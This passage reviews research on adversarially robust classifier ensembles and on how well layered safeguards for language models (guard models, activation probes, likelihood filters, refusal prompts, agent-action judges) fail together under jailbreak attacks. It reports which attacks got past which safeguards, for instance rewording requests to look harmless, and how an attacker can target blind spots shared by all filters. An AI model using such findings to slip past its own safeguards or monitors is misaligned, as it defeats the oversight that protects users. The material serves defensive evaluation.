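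The theorem is about errors on these pairs rather than resistance to a joint attack. It also compares an ensemble of two networks with a single network of the same kind, so the ensemble has twice as many parameters.

Bui, Le and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Ensemble Robustness by Collaboratively Promoting and Demoting Adversarial Robustness*, let a member give up on some adversarial examples. Every member learns to classify the examples made against itself. If it also classifies an example made against another member correctly, training reinforces that answer. If it gets the example wrong, training pushes its prediction toward equal probabilities for all classes. With $x^i$ as the adversarial example for member $i$ and $q$ as the probability that member $n$ gives to the true class of $x^i$, the loss for member $n$ is

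$$L_n(x,y)+L_n(x^n,y)+\frac1{N-1}\sum_{i\ne n}\Big[\lambda_{\mathrm p}\,q\,L_n(x^i,y)-\lambda_{\mathrm d}(1-q)\,H\big(p_n(x^i)\big)\Big].$$

A member that gives every class equal probability does less harm to an ensemble's average than one that is confident in a wrong class. Suppose a two-member ensemble classifies an image of a dog in a ten-class task, and the first member gives "dog" 0.6 and "cat" 0.4. If the second gives "dog" 0.1 and "cat" 0.9, the ensemble wrongly predicts "cat". If the second gives every class 0.1, the ensemble correctly predicts "dog", with an average of 0.35 against 0.25 for "cat".

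The factor $1/(N-1)$ keeps the influence of the other members constant as the ensemble grows, unlike the DVERGE combination. However, all the adversarial examples in this loss are made against single members. An attacker targeting the averaged prediction can look for images to which one member assigns similar probabilities for all classes, and then only needs to make the other misclassify them.

Bui and colleagues report better robustness than earlier ensemble defenses. They also report that a variant that puts more weight on giving up detects many kinds of adversarial example with nearly perfect accuracy. Their paper predates MORA, and a detector like this needs to be tested against an attacker who tries to evade it.

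### Learning from disagreement

In *Learning from Peers*, Li and colleagues proposed collaborative ensemble adversarial training (CEAT), which trains each member with more weight on the images that the other members disagree about. In an ensemble of three, an image that one member classifies correctly and another misclassifies is probably close to the ensemble's decision boundary, and the third member's prediction decides the outcome.

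The adversarial examples $\tilde x$ target the combined output. Let $h_b$ and $h_c$ be the probabilities that members $b$ and $c$ give to the true class. The main addition to member $a$'s loss is

$$\mu\,e^{\mu|h_b(\tilde x)-h_c(\tilde x)|}\,\|f_a(\tilde x)-f_a(x)\|^2 .$$

The squared distance penalizes member $a$ for changing its output under attack, and the exponential raises the penalty when the other two disagree. A similar term, with weight $\lambda$, protects accuracy on unaltered images. CEAT does not reward members for differing from each other.

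Three ResNet-20s trained with CEAT kept 51.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack at an epsilon of 0.031, and 85.7% on unaltered images. With other weights, they scored 46.7% under AutoAttack and 89.1% on unaltered images. The best competing ensemble scored 47.7% under AutoAttack, and DVERGE scored 44.3%. Li and colleagues did not test CEAT against MORA.

An ablation under 20-step PGD separates the contributions:

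| Training | Unaltered images | PGD |
|---|---|---|
| AT on the combined output | 85.5 | 56.4 |
| With the distance penalty | 83.1 | 59.7 |
| With the distance penalty weighted by disagreement | 84.0 | 60.5 |
| Distance penalties on attacked and unaltered images | 85.3 | 58.4 |
| Full CEAT | 85.7 | 59.3 |

Weighting by disagreement, the collaborative part of the method, adds less than one point. Adversarial training on the combined output, without any of the new terms, already scored five points more than the best competitor's 51.4% under the same attack. As in the AdvEOAP experiments, most of the lead over earlier diversity methods does not depend on the new term.

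The comparison is not entirely fair to those methods. ADP, GAL and TRS used a single optimizer for all members, while CEAT gave each member its own. DVERGE and two other competitors trained on examples made against individual members rather than the ensemble's combined output. These choices may explain some of the differences.

The effect of $\mu$ is another reason for caution. Raising it increased accuracy under PGD and its momentum variant but slightly decreased accuracy under C&W and AutoAttack. Li and colleagues ran the ablation only under the first two attacks, where a higher $\mu$ helped.

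### An ensemble without adversarial training

*E-SMAD* (2026) tries to avoid adversarial training. It trains a teacher network, then trains three students to imitate the teacher's predictions on unaltered images. For each student, it divides the teacher's logit for each class by a different number, called a temperature. It always gives the true class the lowest temperature and shuffles the others differently for each student, so that the students learn different relationships among the wrong classes.

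On CIFAR-10 at an epsilon of 0.1, PGD fooled the ensemble on 88.7% of the images it had classified correctly. BIM succeeded on only 40.5%, so it must have stopped far short of the worst case. Both attacks took ten steps of a tenth of epsilon, the same short run that had made ADP look robust in 2019. PGD succeeded slightly less often against the average student, at 87.8%, so the students' differences did not protect the ensemble from it. *E-SMAD* reports no results under AutoAttack or MORA.

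### Comparison with a single network

None of the experiments with DVERGE, AdvEOAP, CEAT or E-SMAD compares an ensemble with a single network of the same total size, so any benefit of the ensemble may come only from having more parameters rather than from having several members. This matters especially for adversarial training. *DVERGE* notes that it needs much larger networks than ordinary training does.

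The available evidence suggests that combining small networks brings only modest gains. Dbouk and Shanbhag's single adversarially trained ResNet-20 had 45.7% accuracy under PGD at an epsilon of 8/255, while the eight-member ensemble in the DVERGE experiments had 48.9% at the slightly smaller epsilon of 0.03. The ensemble's advantage was about three points, but the comparison is rough because the two groups trained their networks differently.

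Li and colleagues also enlarged a CEAT ensemble of three ResNet-20s in two ways. One added a fourth ResNet-20, and the other replaced two members with deeper networks, a ResNet-26 and a ResNet-32. Both changes raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 51.8% to between 52.8% and 53.2%, so deeper members helped about as much as an additional one.

Training an AdvEOAP ensemble of N members takes N times as long as training a single model, and each prediction requires running all N members. The diversity penalty adds little time, raising one pass through CIFAR-10 from 123.8 to 125.5 seconds. A fair comparison would train one larger network with the same images and the same total computing time, then attack both models with AutoAttack and the ensemble with MORA as well.

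Single networks have reached much higher accuracies than any of these ensembles. The best adversarially trained network in Fort and Lakshminarayanan's 2024 comparison kept 73.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, about 22 points more than CEAT, and the record may have risen since. Because the ensembles consist of very small networks, this gap does not measure the value of diversity. But it does mean that their results provide little evidence about whether diversity would improve the strongest models.

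## Measuring diversity among safeguards for language models

Companies that deploy language models often use several safeguards against harmful answers. One may filter prompts, another may classify the model's responses, and a third may monitor its internal activations. These safeguards also form an ensemble, but designers choose them for their different mechanisms instead of training them to differ. Any one of them can usually block a request, so a harmful request succeeds only if it gets past them all. If two safeguards each miss 10% of attacks and their misses are independent, only 1% of attacks get past both.

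In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) tested whether safeguards fail on different attacks. They drew on reliability engineering, where researchers had found that failures are rarely independent even without an attacker.

### Why separately built programs fail together

Engineers sometimes have several teams write the same program in the hope that the versions will have different bugs. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, describe an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, who ran 27 versions on a million test cases. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, although majority votes among three versions were still, on average, about ten times as reliable as single versions. According to *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated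 the experiment with 48 programs written by AI coding agents and again found substantial common failures.

Eckhardt and Lee had offered an explanation in 1985. Reliability engineers call each situation that a system has to handle a demand. Let $P(x)$ be the probability of demand $x$, and let its difficulty $\theta(x)$ be the probability that a randomly chosen version fails on it. Even if two versions fail independently on each particular demand,

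$$\Pr(\text{both fail})=\sum_x P(x)\,\theta(x)^2=\big(\mathbb E[\theta]\big)^2+\mathrm{Var}(\theta).$$

The first term is the probability of a joint failure if versions failed independently, and the second is positive whenever some demands are harder than others. In an example from Littlewood and colleagues, each version fails with probability 0.0058. If failures were independent, two versions would fail together with probability 0.000034, but the true value is 0.0037, about 110 times as high.

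Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, applied this reasoning to systems that detect intrusions into computer networks. If detectors A and B miss attack $x$ with probabilities $\theta_A(x)$ and $\theta_B(x)$, and their average miss rates are $Q_A$ and $Q_B$, then

$$\Pr(\text{both miss})=Q_AQ_B+\mathrm{Cov}(\theta_A,\theta_B).$$

The covariance is negative if each detector tends to catch what the other misses, so two well-chosen detectors can do better than independence.

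### Three meanings of failing together

When an attacker can adapt to each safeguard, Alotaibi and Ahmed distinguish three quantities:

- **Behavior level:** whether the same harmful requests get past both safeguards when the attacker prepares a separate prompt for each.
- **Prompt level:** whether both safeguards let the same prompt through.
- **Assembled stack:** how often an attack on all the safeguards together succeeds.

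The success rate of attacks that transfer between an ensemble's members can differ greatly from that of attacks on the ensemble as a whole. With DVERGE's image classifiers, attacks on one member rarely fooled another, but an attack on the combined output nearly always succeeded.

For two safeguards that let the same prompts through at rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, the joint rate is

$$\Pr(\text{both fail})=p_1p_2+\phi\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)},$$

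where $\phi$ is the correlation between their failures. With both rates at 10%, the pair fails 1% of the time if $\phi=0$ and 6.4% if $\phi=0.6$. Alotaibi and Ahmed also calculate $\phi$ at the behavior level, but there it does not give the joint failure rate, because the prompts differ.

### The safeguards and the attacks

In the main experiments, the safeguards protected Vicuna-7B, a 2023 open model with weak safety training. Alotaibi and Ahmed chose it because they could not measure correlated failures if attacks almost never succeeded. They repeated the experiments on Llama-2-7b-chat, which refuses far more readily.

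Both attacks started from 100 harmful requests in a public benchmark and adapted to the safeguard under test. The first searched automatically through different framings of each request, trying a median of 720 candidates. The second used another language model to reword the request in light of the target's replies, and tried only 24. An automated grader judged whether the answers were harmful. With three repetitions, each success rate on Vicuna in this table covers 300 attempts:

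| Safeguard | How it works | First attack | Second attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.74 | 0.22 |
| Guard model | A separate 8-billion-parameter network classifies prompts and answers | 0.03 | 0.19 |
| Perturbation aggregator | Runs several altered copies of the prompt and takes a majority | 0.65 | 0.19 |
| Likelihood filter | Blocks text that is improbable under the protected model | 0.72 | 0.24 |
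| Middle-layer probe | Classifies the protected model's activations halfway through | 0.73 | 0.21 |
| Early-layer probe | Does the same near the start | 0.75 | 0.21 |
| Token-anomaly statistic | Blocks prompts with unusual surface patterns | 0.74 | 0.24 |
| Refusal-priming prompt | Adds an instruction that encourages refusal | 0.75 | 0.07 |

### The estimates and their uncertainty

Under the first attack, the 15 safeguard pairs without the guard model had behavior-level correlations between 0.49 and 0.65. Repeated runs of the same attack with no safeguard had correlations between 0.56 and 0.66, with an average of 0.62. No pair exceeded that average by more than 0.026, and the typical 95% interval for a pair was 0.34 wide. The experiment therefore could not distinguish any pair's shared failures from the attack's tendency to succeed on the same requests each time. Pairs with the guard model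 had correlations near zero, but only because so few attacks got past it.

Much of the correlation came from differences in difficulty between requests, as in Eckhardt and Lee's model. When Alotaibi and Ahmed accounted for how often each request succeeded against the unprotected model, the average correlation for the 15 pairs fell from 0.585 to 0.171, a reduction of 71%. The reduction was 48% under the second attack and 34% on Llama-2. The Llama-2 results do not allow a clear comparison between pairs, because the first attack succeeded on only about 15% of requests without safeguards and the correlation between runs varied from 0.17 to 0.50.

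At the prompt level, the likelihood filter and the early-layer probe were perfectly correlated on 800 shared prompts because neither blocked any of them, not because they shared a blind spot. A high block rate can also be misleading. On Llama-2, the middle-layer probe blocked 514 of 800 prompts but hardly changed the outcome, because most of those prompts would have failed anyway. Alotaibi and Ahmed recommend always running the same prompts on the unprotected model.

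The full stack let through 2% of the first attack's attempts (95% interval 1% to 4%), which was not clearly better than the guard model's 3%. The other six safeguards together let through 57%, compared with 65% for the best of them alone. The predicted rate for the six together, based only on the requests that had got past all six separately, was 47%.

The prediction was too optimistic. Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the gap between 0.47 and 0.57 to interactions between safeguards, but chance may explain much of it. A single run against the unprotected model succeeded on 0.74 of requests, but with a correlation of 0.62 between runs, two runs would both succeed on only 0.67. Combining separate runs therefore lowers the prediction by 0.07 even without safeguards, and the gaps for the four pairs they tested were 0.07 to 0.09.

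Interactions between safeguards are easier to see with harmless requests, because no attack search adds randomness. When tested separately, the seven safeguards refused 60 of 100 such requests between them. The combined stack refused 83, including 23 that no safeguard had refused on its own.

### Why the attacker and the protected model matter

The guard model let through 3% of attempts under the first attack (interval 2% to 6%) and 19% under the second (interval 15% to 24%). The second attack tried about one-thirtieth as many candidates as the first, so a larger search cannot explain its advantage. The guard model usually detected the first attack's framings as attempts to misuse the model, but the second attack reworded the request itself to look harmless.

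Alotaibi and Ahmed note that the guard model still stopped 81% of attempts at the second attack. But 78% of attempts failed with no safeguard, so the guard model may have contributed very little. The refusal-priming prompt had the opposite pattern. It was useless against the first attack but was the most effective safeguard against the second, though a longer search might have defeated it.

Results also depend on the protected model. With the same prompts, the perturbation aggregator lowered attack success from 0.76 to 0.54 on Vicuna, but on Llama-2 the rates were 0.15 without it and 0.17 with it. Alotaibi and Ahmed conclude that a diversity figure applies to a particular combination of safeguards, attacker and protected model, and may not hold if any of them changes.

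Combining figures from different attacks can therefore make a stack look much safer than it is. Multiplying the guard model's 0.03 under the first attack by the refusal-priming prompt's 0.07 under the second gives 0.002. Even if the safeguards fail independently, the product is 0.02 when both figures come from the first attack and 0.01 when both come from the second. The likelihood filter is a more extreme case, because it blocked every prompt in a test with one fixed, machine-generated suffix but none of the first attack's prompts. A designer who relied on the suffix test would predict perfect protection from any stack that included the filter.

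Coincident-failure models have a similar problem because they average over a fixed distribution of demands, $P(x)$. This is reasonable for a nuclear reactor's protection system, since temperatures and pressures do not seek out its bugs. An attacker does. Suppose two detectors face three kinds of attack and miss each kind independently:

| Kind of attack | Share of attacks | Detector A misses | Detector B misses | Both miss |
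|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 49.5% | 10% | 90% | 9% |
| Second | 49.5% | 90% | 10% | 9% |
| Third | 1% | 90% | 90% | 81% |

Each detector misses about half of this mixture, but both miss only 9.7% of it, much less than the 25% expected if their misses were independent. However, an attacker who discovers the third kind and uses only that will succeed 81% of the time.

Littlewood and Strigini acknowledged that attackers control the mix of attacks and recommended measuring detectors separately for each category of attack. This would reveal the weakness in the example if the testers knew about the third kind of attack. Gashi, Povyakalo and Strigini later modeled the attacker's effort as well, in *Diversity, Safety and Security in Embedded Systems*.

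Measurements on a fixed set of attacks can still show which safeguards miss the same attacks in that set. In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Chenglin Yang (2026) tested filters that review an AI agent's proposed actions before it carries them out. A set of fixed rules and a language-model judge both missed 1.3% of 560 dangerous actions, close to the 1.4% expected if their misses were independent. Two judges that each missed 10.5% of the actions both missed 5.2%, compared with an expected 1.1%. Yang warns that these figures do not describe the worst case, since someone familiar with the rules could word a dangerous action to get past all of them.

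### Mixed architectures and disagreement

Designers often hope that safeguards with different architectures will have different weaknesses. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, compared four classifiers that score how unsafe a prompt is. Two used DeBERTa, a small architecture, and the other two, Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, were large language models. Leong attacked one of the DeBERTa classifiers, took the 49 prompts that it then scored as safe, and measured how far apart each pair of classifiers scored them.

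Pairs of classifiers from different families had no clear advantage over pairs from the same family. The type of pair explained 1.1% of the variation in disagreement (p = 0.070). The two DeBERTa classifiers disagreed the most, averaging 0.90 on a scale from 0 to 1. An alarm based on disagreement caught 46 of the 49 prompts with that pair and 37 with Llama Guard as the second classifier.

This is weak evidence against mixing architectures, because all six pairs reuse the same four models and only one same-family pair includes the attacked classifier. Leong says the design cannot rule out an effect.

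Disagreement between classifiers after an attack on one of them is also different from resistance to transfer, and neither measures resistance to a joint attack. In a separate test, none of 50 successful attacks on DeBERTa fooled Llama Guard. Leong did not test a joint attack on that pair, but did test one on two versions of a larger DeBERTa model from different stages of training. It fooled both versions on 6 of the 13 prompts that both had originally flagged. When the attack targeted only one version, it fooled another version in 2 of 28 eligible cases. The samples are small and the prompts differed, but the pattern of low transfer and greater vulnerability to a joint attack resembles DVERGE's.

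### What carries over from image classifiers

Two lessons from image classifiers apply to safeguards for language models. Testing members individually cannot replace attacking the whole ensemble. A weak attack can also make members look more diverse than they are, so Alotaibi and Ahmed advise treating an estimate from a weaker attacker as an upper bound on diversity.

The robustness measure used for image classifiers does not work for language models. An image attack has to keep its changes within a set limit, epsilon, and the correct label is known. With a language model, an attacker can rewrite the whole prompt, so there is no equivalent limit at which to compare defenses, and someone has to judge whether the answer is harmful. Alotaibi and Ahmed's grader changed its verdict in 4.7% of repeated comparisons, even with identical input.

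An attack on averaged image classifiers can succeed by fooling a minority of them, but when any safeguard in a stack can veto, an attack has to get past them all. The drawback is that each safeguard's refusals of harmless requests add up.

The training methods also do not transfer directly to language model safeguards. ADP compares members' probabilities for the same set of classes, but a likelihood filter and an added instruction have no such set in common. GAL and TRS compare members' input gradients, but text changes in whole tokens instead of small continuous steps. Nobody trained Alotaibi and Ahmed's seven safeguards to differ, so their experiment does not show whether such training would help.
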